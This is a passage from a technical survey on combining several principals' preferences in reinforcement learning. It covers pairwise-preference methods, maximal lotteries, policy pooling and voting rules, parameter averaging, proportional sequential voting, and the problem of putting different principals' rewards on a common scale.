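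Swamy and colleagues' algorithm, self-play preference optimisation, needs only one player. If two copies of a learning algorithm start with the same policy, they receive the same feedback because the game is symmetric, so they make the same updates and remain identical. In practice, the agent generates several trajectories, a person or a model compares them in pairs, and each trajectory's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The average of the policies then approaches a maximal lottery.

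Swamy and colleagues tested this on simulated control tasks. When the combined preferences of several simulated groups formed a cycle, the agent with a fitted reward always learned a deterministic policy, while the self-play agent consistently found the equilibrium.

### Long tasks

These methods compare complete responses or trajectories, so the task must have an end. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to tasks that may never end. Its model, the Markov decision contest, has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, but replaces the reward with a margin $M(z,z')$, which measures the strength of the preference for one state-action pair, $z$, over another, $z'$. For a group, the margin can again be the difference between two shares of voters.

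To compare two policies, one picks a random moment from the long run of each and looks at the margin between them. Let $x_\pi(z)$ be the long-run share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on the pair $z$, which is an occupancy measure without discounting. The policy is optimal if its average margin is never negative, whichever policy $\pi'$ it faces:

$$\sum_{z,\,z'} x_\pi(z)\, x_{\pi'}(z')\, M(z,z') \ge 0$$

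If X, Y and Z are actions the agent can take at any time, it can satisfy this condition by spending a third of its time on each.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, although it may have to randomise, and show that a linear program can find one. For the earlier example with 20 states and 4 actions, the program has 101 variables and 181 constraints, whereas a direct search would involve about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. The program is small because one linear equation per state and the requirement that the shares of time are non-negative and sum to 1 fully describe the occupancy polytope. Solving a contest is therefore in the same complexity class as solving an ordinary MDP.

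Both results assume that each deterministic policy has a single set of recurring states, which it eventually reaches from any starting state. This excludes some irreversible decisions. In the hotel example, under a policy of never expanding, the hotel stays old or expanded depending on how it started. The model also compares single moments, so, as with Markovian rewards, the state must record any history the principals care about.

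For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration. In each round, the algorithm scores every state-action pair by how it compares on average with a pair drawn at random from the current policy's occupancy measure. It treats these scores as rewards, works out the long-run value of each action and makes the better actions more likely. It returns a policy whose occupancy measure is the average over all the rounds. The guaranteed distance from the optimum shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that distance takes four times as many rounds.

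They compared two versions of this algorithm with Swamy and colleagues' method on 13 simulated robot tasks of up to 2,048 steps, with ten training runs each. Eleven were standard tasks in which the margin was a difference in reward. One version learned significantly faster than Swamy and colleagues' method on seven of these and slower on one, and the other was faster on six and slower on one. Both versions were faster on the other two tasks, which had cyclic preferences. In one of these, a walking robot's height is preferred to its speed, speed to stability, and stability to height, so the best policy spends a third of its time on each.

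The new algorithm also receives more detailed feedback, since it can compare individual moments while Swamy and colleagues' method compares whole trajectories. In another test, its advantage shrank in most tasks as the researchers averaged the comparisons over longer stretches. Programs supplied all the preferences, and it is unclear whether people could judge isolated moments of a long task as reliably.

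### Preferences that no reward can express

Some preferences cannot be expressed by a reward even though they have no cycles. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies them in a model called the Direct Preference Process. The preferences rank probability distributions over complete trajectories, and both the environment and the agent may depend on the whole history. An optimal policy must be the best way to continue from every history that can occur, so it is dynamically consistent by definition.

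They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent. Consistency means that if distribution B is at least as good as A, and each is mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportions, the mixture with B is at least as good as the mixture with A. This is weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference. It is still enough for the agent to work backwards from the last step and pick a best action at each history.

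In one example, about unacceptable risk, any plan with no chance of a disaster is better than any plan with some chance, and risky plans are compared only by their probability of disaster. Another example uses one utility to rank plans and a second to break ties, which is the lexicographic priority discussed earlier. An agent that puts Alice first and Bob second therefore has an optimal policy, although no reward expresses its goal.

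Without consistency, there may be no optimal policy even if the preferences are complete and transitive. In the counterexample by Colaço Carr and colleagues (2023), an action is good if an early event is sure to have happened, and bad otherwise. At the start, the best plan is to avoid the action even if the event occurs, but once the event has occurred, the best continuation is to take the action.

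The theorem doesn't cover majority cycles either, because it assumes transitivity. It also assumes that the agent can compare any two distributions. If an agent considers one trajectory better than another only when all its principals agree, many pairs will be incomparable. Drago and colleagues study such incomplete rankings of trajectories and try to represent them with a list of utilities, so that one trajectory ranks at least as high as another exactly when it scores at least as high on every utility in the list.

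A complete ranking needs only one utility, which the agent can get by numbering the trajectories in order. For an incomplete ranking, Drago and colleagues prove that finding the shortest list of utilities is NP-hard. Even getting reasonably close to the shortest length is intractable in the worst case, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. They give a faster method that uses as many utilities as there are trajectories in the largest group in which no two are comparable. But its running time depends on the total number of trajectories, and with 20 states and 4 actions there can be about 10¹⁹ trajectories of ten steps.

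Drago and colleagues also define a way to compare policies without choosing a utility. One policy dominates another if it is better under every utility that fits the ranking. With a complete ranking, this is easy to check, because the dominant policy must be at least as likely as the other to produce one of the $n$ best trajectories, for every $n$. With an incomplete ranking, the obvious method is to check every way of completing it. They know of no efficient method and suspect that none exists.

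### Comparisons ignore intensity

Many policies do not dominate each other, and choosing between them requires knowing how much better one trajectory is than another. In an example from Drago and colleagues, a principal ranks three trajectories as best, middle and worst. One policy gives the best trajectory 50% of the time and the middle one 50% of the time. A riskier policy gives the best one 80% of the time and the worst one 20% of the time. If the trajectories are worth 4, 2 and 0, the riskier policy has the higher expected utility, 3.2 to 3. If the worst is instead worth −2, the safer policy is better, 3 to 2.8.

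The ranking is the same in both cases, so an agent that only compares trajectories in pairs must choose the same policy in both. If we draw one trajectory from each policy, the riskier policy's trajectory is better 40% of the time and worse 20% of the time. Pairwise comparison therefore selects the riskier policy even for a principal who prefers the safer one.

With several principals, the maximal lottery can be worse for everyone than another available plan. Suppose that in the cycle above each principal's first choice is worth 10, the second 9 and the third 0, and that a fourth plan, W, is worth 8 to all three. W loses to X by two votes to one because Alice and Carol prefer X, and it loses to Y and Z by the same margin. The maximal lottery therefore never chooses W and gives each principal an expected return of about 6.3. All three would be better off with W, so the lottery isn't Pareto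 optimal. If the principals compared whole policies by expected return, they would unanimously prefer W to the lottery, but X would still beat W, and the agent would again face a cycle.

A defender of pairwise comparison can reply that the agent may have no reliable information about how strongly each principal cares. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons generally cannot reveal which option has the highest total welfare, since a vote of two to one looks the same whether the majority cares slightly or a great deal. They mention that richer feedback, such as how long people take to answer, might help. There is also a limit on how much welfare Nash learning can lose, but the example with W shows that the loss can fall on every principal at once.

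The Markov decision contest could take intensity into account, because its margins can be of any size. If each principal's margin is the difference between two of their rewards, and the agent adds these margins, the optimal policy is the one that maximises the sum of rewards. But the agent would again need a common scale for the principals' rewards. Limiting each principal to one vote per comparison removes that need, but treats all preferences as equally strong.

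### When a lottery is hard to accept

Whichever plan in the cycle the lottery selects, two of the three principals prefer the same alternative. If it selects X, Bob and Carol both prefer Z to X. If the agent let them keep voting, they would switch to Z, then to Y, then back to X, so they have to accept the first draw as final.

A lottery is easiest to accept when the decision recurs. A family whose members disagree in this way about three restaurants can visit each a third of the time, so no single draw is final. A lottery is much harder to accept for a single decision with high stakes, such as who receives a donor heart. The people who lose may reasonably ask why, and the agent could only answer that the draw went against them. In a perfectly symmetrical cycle, however, no rule can give a better answer, because any definite choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the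 names. The lottery at least gives all three principals the same chance of getting their favourite.

The objection is stronger when the majorities differ in size. Suppose that 100 principals rank the plans as follows:

| Ranking | Principals |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 45 |
| Y, Z, X | 25 |
| Z, X, Y | 26 |
| X, Z, Y | 4 |

X beats Y by 75 votes to 25, Y beats Z by 70 to 30, and Z beats X by 51 to 49. The maximal lottery chooses Z about 54% of the time, X about 43% and Y about 2%, although 49 principals put X first and only 26 put Z first. If two of the 51 who prefer Z to X changed their minds, X would beat both other plans and the lottery would always choose it. So the probabilities change gradually only while the cycle lasts. Ranked pairs, the rule from the previous section that skips the narrowest majority in a cycle like this one, would choose X both before and after the change.

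## Pooling behaviour: mixing actions, taking turns and voting step by step

Every method so far needs information about how the principals compare different courses of action, whether from rewards, ranks or pairwise votes. If each principal supplies only the policy they want the agent to follow, the agent can combine these policies without needing such comparisons.

Pooling behaviour has practical advantages. Nobody has to write down a reward function or compare it with anyone else's, because Alice's favourite policy stays the same whatever units she measures reward in. Each principal's share is also easy to check. If ten departments own an agent, it can follow each department's policy a tenth of the time. The agent can also use existing policies. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) points out that the number of possible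 combinations grows exponentially with the number of goals. Ten goals have 1,023 combinations, too many to train a policy for each, but ten policies would be enough if the agent could combine them on demand.

### One toss, many tosses or turns

Suppose an agent makes two moves, each either left or right. Alice gets 1 if both moves are left, and Bob gets 1 if both are right. Any other sequence gives both of them 0. Alice's policy is always to go left, and Bob's is always to go right.

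With an initial lottery, the agent tosses a coin once and follows the winner's policy to the end. Alice and Bob each have an expected return of 0.5.

With action averaging, the agent averages the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. Here that means the agent tosses a coin before every move. The four possible sequences are equally likely, so Alice and Bob each expect only 0.25, and half the time the agent achieves nothing for either of them. If the task had ten moves that all had to match, Alice and Bob would each expect about 0.001, while the single toss would still give them 0.5 each.

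The agent could also take turns. If it switches after every move, it always goes left and then right, which is worthless to both. If it switches after every task, Alice gets 1 from the first task and Bob gets 1 from the next, so on average they do as well as with the lottery, without depending on luck. But this requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins. In the taxi experiment described earlier, Fan and colleagues had to search for the best switching interval.

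The same problem arises when combining language models. Chandak and colleagues suggest combining several models by treating each one's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) as its preferences. A text that begins as one model's answer and ends as another's could easily be as useless as the sequence left-right.

### Averaging occupancy measures

Averaging two occupancy measures has the same effect as the single toss, unlike averaging action probabilities. When the two moves have equal weight and the state records the first move, Alice's policy has an occupancy of 1/2 for going left at the start and 1/2 for going left after left. Bob's has 1/2 for going right at the start and 1/2 for going right after right. The average gives each of these four state-action pairs 1/4.

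The policy recovered from this average goes left or right with probability one half each at the start. Once the agent has gone left, only left has any occupancy, so it goes left again with certainty. Alice and Bob again expect 0.5 each.

In general, if policy $\pi_i$ has weight $\lambda_i$ and visits state $s$ with total occupancy $d_i(s)$, the policy recovered from the average is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i\, d_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_i \lambda_i\, d_i(s)}$$

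Each policy therefore counts in proportion to how often it visits the state. Bob's policy never reaches the state that follows left, so it has no influence there. Action averaging leaves out $d_i(s)$, so it gives Bob's policy half the influence in that state, which only Alice's policy would reach. The two methods give the same result if all the policies visit every state equally often.

The difference matters for the voting rules of Alamdari and colleagues, which treat occupancy measures as candidates. The midpoint of two candidates gives each principal the average of the two candidates' returns, which would not be true if the candidates were tables of action probabilities.

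### Missing the compromise

Even a single coin toss can be wasteful. In the example with three plans, Alice's favourite, A, gives her 10 and Bob 0, while Bob's favourite, B, gives her 0 and him 1. Tossing a coin between them gives Alice an expected 5 and Bob 0.5. Both would prefer plan C, which gives them 7 and 0.8, but the agent never considers it because neither of them put it first.

Changing the odds does not help. When the chance of A is between 20% and 70%, C is better for both principals. For any other lottery between A and B, both would do better with some mixture of C and either A or B. This lottery also uses only first choices, while a maximal lottery at least takes account of every pairwise comparison.

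Ecoffet and Lehman call this flaw "No Compromise". In their example, three actions have values of 0, 99 and 100 under one moral theory and 100, 99 and 0 under another. An agent that picks a theory at random and follows it never takes the middle action, even though that action almost fully satisfies both theories.

Ecoffet and Lehman also warn against repeating the lottery. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.1% to a theory that favours shutting down the internet forever. If the agent draws a theory at every step, the chance that it has acted on this one at least once is about 63% after a thousand steps and over 99% after five thousand. A single draw before deployment would limit the danger, but they doubt that this is practical, because many teams would deploy agents, each with its own draw, and every change to the weights would require another. An initial lottery would meet Diamond's demand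 for a fair chance, but disastrous policies would get that chance too.

### Multiplying policies

An agent can find the compromise if the policies contain more than a first choice. Suppose each principal's policy makes better options more likely:

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta r_i(a)}}{Z_i}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is a reference policy, such as a language model before fine-tuning, $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy follows the reward $r_i$, and $Z_i$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one for a principal who wants a high reward but also wants the agent to stay close to the reference. Now take the weighted geometric mean of the policies, with weights that add up to 1. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

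$$\prod_i \pi_i(a)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \sum_i w_i r_i(a)}$$

The pooled policy has the same form as each principal's own policy, with $\sum_i w_i r_i$ in place of $r_i$. It is therefore exactly optimal for the weighted sum of rewards, although the agent never saw any rewards.

For the three plans, divide Alice's returns by 10 so that both principals' scales run from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$, equal weights and a reference policy that picks each plan a third of the time, the probabilities are:

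| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Bob's | 0% | 88% | 12% |
| Ordinary average | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Geometric mean | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The geometric mean of the two policies takes C 86% of the time, even though neither policy takes it often. The geometric mean multiplies the policies' probabilities, so A and B both end up with small products because Bob's policy almost never takes A and Alice's almost never takes B. For the same reason, a principal whose policy gives an action zero probability has a veto over it.

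Geometric pooling still depends on units. If Alice's returns stay at 10, 0 and 7 and $\beta$ stays the same, the pooled policy chooses A more than 99% of the time. The larger numbers make her policy more decisive, which gives it more influence on the product. Someone must therefore settle how decisive each policy may be, which implicitly puts the principals' returns on a common scale. Lotteries and turn-taking do not require this comparison.

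### Multiplying at every step

The result above holds for a single choice, including a choice between whole plans. It generally fails when the agent multiplies the policies step by step.

Suppose the agent first decides whether to commit to C or keep A and B open, and then, if it kept them open, chooses between A and B. Each principal's overall probabilities stay as in the table. Alice's policy keeps A and B open 95% of the time and Bob's does so 88% of the time, because each would then choose its own principal's favourite. The pooled policy therefore keeps them open 92% of the time, then picks A or B with equal probability. The probability of C falls from 86% to 8%. Alice's expected return, in her original units, falls from about 6.7 to 5.2 and Bob's from 0.76 to 0.52.

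Ecoffet and Lehman demonstrate the same mistake, known as the illusion of control, with a version of the trolley problem. The agent can save several people from a runaway trolley by pushing a large man onto the tracks, but it must first lie to his guard. Utilitarianism favours pushing him. Under deontology, here a theory that forbids causing harm, the lie is wrong and the push is much worse. When the researchers trained each theory's votes as if that theory would control all later decisions, the agent often lied to the guard but then did not push the man, which suits neither theory.

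In reinforcement learning, the value of an action, written $Q$, is the expected return after taking it. A soft value also includes a bonus for acting randomly, and the matching policy makes each action's probability proportional to an exponential of its soft value. Multiplying such policies is therefore the same as adding their soft values. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that the average of two principals' soft values is an upper limit on the soft value for their average reward. The average can be too high, and the possible error grows with how much the two policies diverge in later states. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this upper limit to any weighted average.

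*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) calculates the error exactly. With two equally weighted principals, no discounting and one decision left, the amount to subtract is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_1(a)\,\pi_2(a)}$$

If the policies are identical, the sum is 1 and the correction is zero. In the example, keeping A and B open has a soft value of about 0.93 for each principal on the rescaled returns. Subtracting the correction of about 0.43 leaves 0.5, well below C's average of 0.75. With more steps, the agent has to compute the correction backwards from the end of the task, which requires much of the planning that pooling was supposed to avoid.

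*Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise finds that adding values is exact for one step but not for longer tasks. It cites an exception for weighted sums of policies when the tasks' rewards differ only at the end. The exception does not extend to multiplying policies, which fails in the example above even though all the rewards come at the end.

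Pooling can work well when the goals hardly conflict. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to make a robot arm stack Lego blocks and another to make it avoid an obstacle, then tested each ten times with the obstacle in the way. With the stacking policy, the arm hit the obstacle every time and stacked the blocks in 30% of the trials. With the avoidance policy, it never stacked them. With the combined policy, it avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. The arm can reach the blocks by many routes, and the blocked one was little better for stacking than the others. When the agent must choose between A and B, there is no similar option that suits both Alice and Bob.

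### Averaging neural networks

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) combine policies by averaging the parameters of neural networks, the numbers that determine how a network behaves. They fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained network, each on a different reward, and take a weighted average of their parameters. Users can change the averaging weights later without more training.

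The method relies on a hypothesis about the averaged network. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of copy $i$ and $R_k(\theta)$ is the return under reward $k$, then

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ge \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The right-hand side is what principal $k$ would expect from an initial lottery that picks copy $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$. If the hypothesis holds, every principal does at least as well with the averaged network as with the lottery.

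It held in Rame and colleagues' experiments. In one, they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to summarise texts, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged networks beat the lottery and nearly matched networks trained on weighted sums of the rewards. On a measure where lower is better, averaging scored 0.367 and training on weighted sums scored 0.340 for news articles. For Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. Averaging needed only two training runs, while training on weighted sums needs a new run for every set of weights.

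The hypothesis has no general proof. Rame and colleagues explain that fine-tuned copies of the same network stay close together, so averaging their parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. Networks trained from scratch usually drift too far apart for this to work.

Their tests also involved fairly mild conflicts. For the conversational assistant, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. In image generation, adding a little of the second network to the first improved the results on both rewards, so the rewards can't have been strongly opposed. The trade-off was sharper in finding objects in pictures, where training on small objects made the network worse at large ones. There, averaging the networks equally did only about as well as the original model. Since averaging parameters resembles averaging predictions, combining two networks trained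 towards very different standards for a good text might well run into the left-right problem, which these experiments did not test.

### Voting at each step

The agent can hold a weighted vote on every action instead of mixing policies. Ecoffet and Lehman designed two such voting rules for moral theories, and both would work equally well with people as the voters.

Under Nash voting, every theory starts with the same budget, and the agent deducts the cost of each vote from it. The theories learn to vote strategically until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

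In one test, the agent could push a large man onto the tracks, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or do nothing and let it hit $X$ people. The theories scored these options as follows:

| Theory | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is the natural compromise if the theories have similar weights and $X$ is large, but Nash voting never chose it, apart from small training errors. Each theory spent its whole budget on its favourite option, so the favourite of the theory with more weight won. In a simpler dilemma with two options, the number of lives at stake made no difference to the result either. When there were two dilemmas in a row and the stakes of the second were unknown, the theories saved some of their budget if little was at stake in the first.

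Variance voting removes the opportunity for strategy by calculating each theory's votes from its values. The agent takes the action with the highest score

$$\sum_i C_i\, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the weight of theory $i$, $\mu_i(s)$ is its average value over the actions in state $s$, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much its values typically vary between actions. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the theory's units. Because $\sigma_i$ is an average over all the situations the agent meets, a theory still has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it. The values also assume that the agent will follow the joint policy afterwards, which prevents the illusion of control. With this rule, the agent chose to switch when the theories had similar weights.

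Variance voting is close to adding rewards. If the $\sigma_i$ stay fixed, the agent maximises $\sum_i w_i Q_i$ with $w_i = C_i/\sigma_i$. Ecoffet and Lehman cite an earlier result that learning the values separately in this way is equivalent to learning from the single reward $\sum_i w_i R_i$, so the voting only determines the weights. Variance voting also requires every theory's reward function, so it loses the advantage of working from policies alone.

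The weights can also be unreliable. When the researchers added an action that both theories rated badly, at −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, the agent often stopped redirecting the trolley and did nothing instead. The extra option increased utilitarianism's $\sigma_i$ much more than deontology's, which weakened utilitarianism's vote on everything else. The weights also depend on the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which each of two policies leads to weights that favour the other, so training never settles. All their experiments used small grid worlds with one training run per variant, and Nash voting was often unstable. The results are therefore evidence of what can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how often it does.

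### A fair share of the decisions

Ecoffet and Lehman's rules can still let one side win every time. Chandak and colleagues want groups to get their share over a series of decisions. In each round, every voter approves some of the options. A group with a share $\alpha$ of the voters that agrees on an option in a share $\beta$ of the rounds should get its way in at least a share $\alpha\beta$ of all the decisions, rounded down to a whole number. For example, if 40% of the voters agree in half of 50 rounds, they should get their way in at least ten.

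Consider four voters and four rounds. Three voters always approve only $a$ and the fourth approves only $b$. Three rules each choose $a$ three times and $b$ once:

- Sequential Phragmén treats each decision as a load of 1 to spread over the people who approve it, and chooses the option that keeps the largest load on any of them lowest. After two decisions for $a$, its supporters carry 2/3 each. A third would raise this to 1, the same as the load on the fourth voter if $b$ wins, so $b$ wins either this round or the next.
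- The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter a budget of 1, and here each decision costs 1. The three supporters of $a$ can pay for three decisions, and the fourth voter pays for one.
- Proportional Approval Voting gives a voter 1 point for the first decision they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and picks the sequence with the most points. Three decisions for $a$ and one for $b$ score 6.5, compared with 6.25 for four decisions for $a$.

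The voting rules give different guarantees to groups that agree only some of the time. Proportional Approval Voting ensures that at least one member of every such group approves as many decisions as the group is owed, but it requires everyone's preferences for all the rounds in advance. Equal Shares requires only the number of rounds in advance, but it protects only groups that agree in every round. Sequential Phragmén requires no information about the future. It ensures that enough decisions have the approval of at least one group member, though this may be a different member each time.

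Deciding without foresight can also be wasteful. Suppose seven people make seven decisions. In the first two rounds, Alice and Bob approve $a$ and the other five approve $b$. In the last five, Alice approves $c$ and everyone else approves $d$. Sequential Phragmén chooses $b$ twice, $d$ four times and $c$ once, so Alice likes one decision, Bob four and the others six each. Choosing $a$ once, $b$ once and $d$ five times would have given Bob two more decisions he liked without leaving anyone worse off. Proportional Approval Voting is always Pareto optimal in this sense, but finding its best sequence is NP-hard. A faster version that improves one decision at a time keeps the rule's fairness guarantee.

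In simulations with 20 or 50 voters and 50 rounds, Chandak and colleagues compared these rules with choosing the most popular option and with turn-taking, where one voter decides each round. Choosing the most popular option gave the highest average satisfaction, but when the voters fell into separate groups, the least satisfied quarter often approved almost none of the decisions. Turn-taking had the lowest average in every set-up. It also did much worse than the proportional rules for the less satisfied voters, because the voter deciding each round ignored everyone else's approvals. On real ballots from California and Colorado, Proportional Approval Voting spread satisfaction more evenly than choosing the most popular option and had almost the same average.

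Another experiment used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. Preference models for 197 countries, one per country, voted on 100 dilemmas, each with 100 options chosen to cause disagreement. A single model trained on equal numbers of answers from every country chose the most popular option in 84% of the dilemmas. The proportional rules agreed with that model less often and produced a more equal distribution. Giving every country the same amount of data therefore did not give each country an equal share of the decisions.

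*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) helps explain this by distinguishing two ways of combining preferences. A system can combine them once into a single way of scoring options and reuse it in every round, as the single model does, or combine them afresh for each decision. A fixed score does not depend on who lost the last round, whereas the three proportional rules take account of every decision in the series.

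All three rules assume that the rounds are independent. If each move in the left-right task counts as a round, Alice approves left and Bob approves right both times. Sequential Phragmén then chooses one move for each of them, which is perfectly proportional but gives neither of them anything of value. Chandak and colleagues note that voters can adjust their approvals as the rounds go on. After a first move to the left, Bob can no longer gain anything from this task. If he abstains from the second vote, the agent goes left again. Alice now carries the load of two decisions, so the rule follows Bob's approvals in the next task. The agent then takes turns by task, but only because Bob saw how the two moves were connected.

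## Whether the principals' rewards can be put on one scale

Geometric pooling and variance voting can find a compromise, but only after someone has settled how strongly each principal counts. Adding rewards requires the same decision, and its critics consider this their main argument. The three plans from the earlier sections show the problem:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum | Bob × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
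| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 7 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 8 | 15 |

With the first set of numbers the agent follows A, and with the second it follows C. Bob ranks the plans, and all lotteries over them, the same way in both cases, so his choices can't show which set is right. Adding a constant to his returns doesn't change which plan the agent follows, because it raises every plan's sum equally. Multiplying his returns can change it, so someone has to supply the ratios between the principals' scales. With ten principals, there are nine such ratios.

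### What choices reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited data of a given kind. If a person ranks all lotteries over trajectories, her rankings determine her returns up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

The rewards for single steps are less certain, because of a change called potential shaping. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

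$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the hotel example, Alice's discount factor was 2/3, and expanding at once gave her −1 in the first year and 6 in every later year. If $\Phi$ is 0 for the old hotel and 3 for the expanded one, shaping changes her rewards to 1 in the first year and 5 in every later year. Her return is 11 either way, and never expanding still gives her 9. Each step subtracts the $\Phi$ that the previous step added, so shaping changes her return only by a constant, which is 0 here. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that shaping and rescaling the rewards correspond exactly to affine transformations of the returns. If the principals share a discount factor, shaping doesn't affect which policy has the highest sum of returns.

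Someone's actions reveal much less about their rewards than their ranking of lotteries does. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms that infer a reward function from an optimal policy. If Bob always follows B, we learn only that B is his best plan. A and C might be worth 0 and 0.8 to him, or 0.8 and 0, or −9 and −10. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly which changes to a reward function leave the optimal actions the same, and these include many besides multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

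This matters for voting over policies too. The rules of Alamdari and colleagues do not depend on a principal's units, but they do depend on ranks, and reward functions that fit the same behaviour can give different ranks. Suppose we know only that Alice always follows A. If C is worth 7 to her, its rank by volume is 0.7, but if C is worth 1, its rank is 0.1. Its Borda score is then 1.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, compared with 1 each for A and B. The voting rules therefore also need something like each principal's ranking of lotteries, but they do not need the ratios between the principals' scales.

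We can use people's mistakes to measure the ratios if we know how reliably each person chooses. In the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the worse option more often when the difference in reward is small. That difference can be multiplied by a parameter $\beta$ for how reliably a person chooses. Skalse and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ is known, the choice frequencies determine even the reward's multiplier. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise. Someone who picks the better option 95% of the time might see a difference of 3 and have a $\beta$ of 1, or see a difference of 1 and have a $\beta$ of 3. Giving all the principals the same $\beta$ puts them on one scale by assuming that a more consistent chooser cares more, when she may only be paying closer attention.

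The inferred reward sizes also depend on what people are assumed to be judging. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Most models add up the rewards within each clip, so they predict that people prefer the first. Knox and colleagues expect people to prefer the second because the driving is better. Their own model, based on how far each clip departs from optimal decisions, predicted real preferences more accurately.

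A reward inferred in one environment may also be wrong in another. If an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 0 and 10 for those outcomes produce the same behaviour as 5 and 5. In a new environment where the first outcome is certain, the action is worth either 0 or 5. Weights that balanced Alice and Bob in the first environment could therefore favour one of them in the second.

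### Scaling everyone from 0 to 1

The most popular repair is the rescaling used to score the warehouse experiment:

$$\hat{J}_i(\pi) = \frac{J_i(\pi) - \min J_i}{\max J_i - \min J_i}$$

Multiplying Bob's rewards by 10 no longer changes the scores. On this scale C scores 0.7 + 0.8 = 1.5, and A and B score 1 each, so the agent follows C.

Economists call the sum of these scaled returns relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived it in 1999 from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions, as Brandl (2020) recounts in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*. Brandl illustrates the weakening with two people and three options. The first option is worth 1 to one person and 0 to the other, the second is worth 0 and 1, and the third is worth $\alpha$ to both. Each person's order of the options is the same whether $\alpha$ is 0.01 or 0.99, so Arrow's independence condition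 requires the same group ranking in both cases. The weaker condition allows the group to rank the third option last when $\alpha$ is 0.01 and first when it is 0.99, which seems more reasonable.

But the scale depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose there is also a new plan D (not the one used for Harsanyi's theorem) that is worth 0 to Alice and −9 to Bob. Bob's returns now run from −9 to 1, so his score is 0.9 for A, 1 for B and 0.98 for C. The totals are 1.9 for A, 1 for B, 1.68 for C and 0 for D. Adding D makes the agent switch from C to A, even though both principals prefer A and C to D.

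One response is to leave out dominated plans like D when setting the scale. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) scales utilities over the Pareto front instead of over all the alternatives, and on that scale C wins again. But if D gives Alice 11 instead of 0, it is Pareto optimal, because no other plan gives her as much, so it stays in the scale. The totals are then about 1.81 for A, 1.62 for C and 1 each for B and D, so D again makes A win, although D itself is far from winning.

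Another response is to count only the options available at the time. This is risky for an agent that makes a series of decisions. Suppose its first move leads either to D or to a state where it can choose between A, B and C. At the start all four plans are possible, so it plans to follow A. After the first move D is no longer possible, and if the agent rescales the returns it switches to C, even though the only change is that it has ruled out a plan it never wanted.

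Rescaling for each decision can also produce cycles. When there are only two options, each person's favourite counts 1 and the other counts 0, so the sum is a count of votes. Alice, Bob and Carol's preferences over plans X, Y and Z then produce the same cycle as before. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that cycles can arise under every method that scales utilities by a statistical property, such as their range or variance, separately for each decision. The agent can avoid both problems by fixing the scale once, over a broad set of possible situations, but the designers then have to decide whether that set includes D.

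### Equalising the variance

Sen argued in 1970 that the 0-to-1 rule was not the only symmetrical one, since one could instead give each person's worst option 0 and make their utilities for all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* looks for a principled choice among such rules, mainly for combining moral theories, and tentatively recommends giving all the utility functions the same variance.

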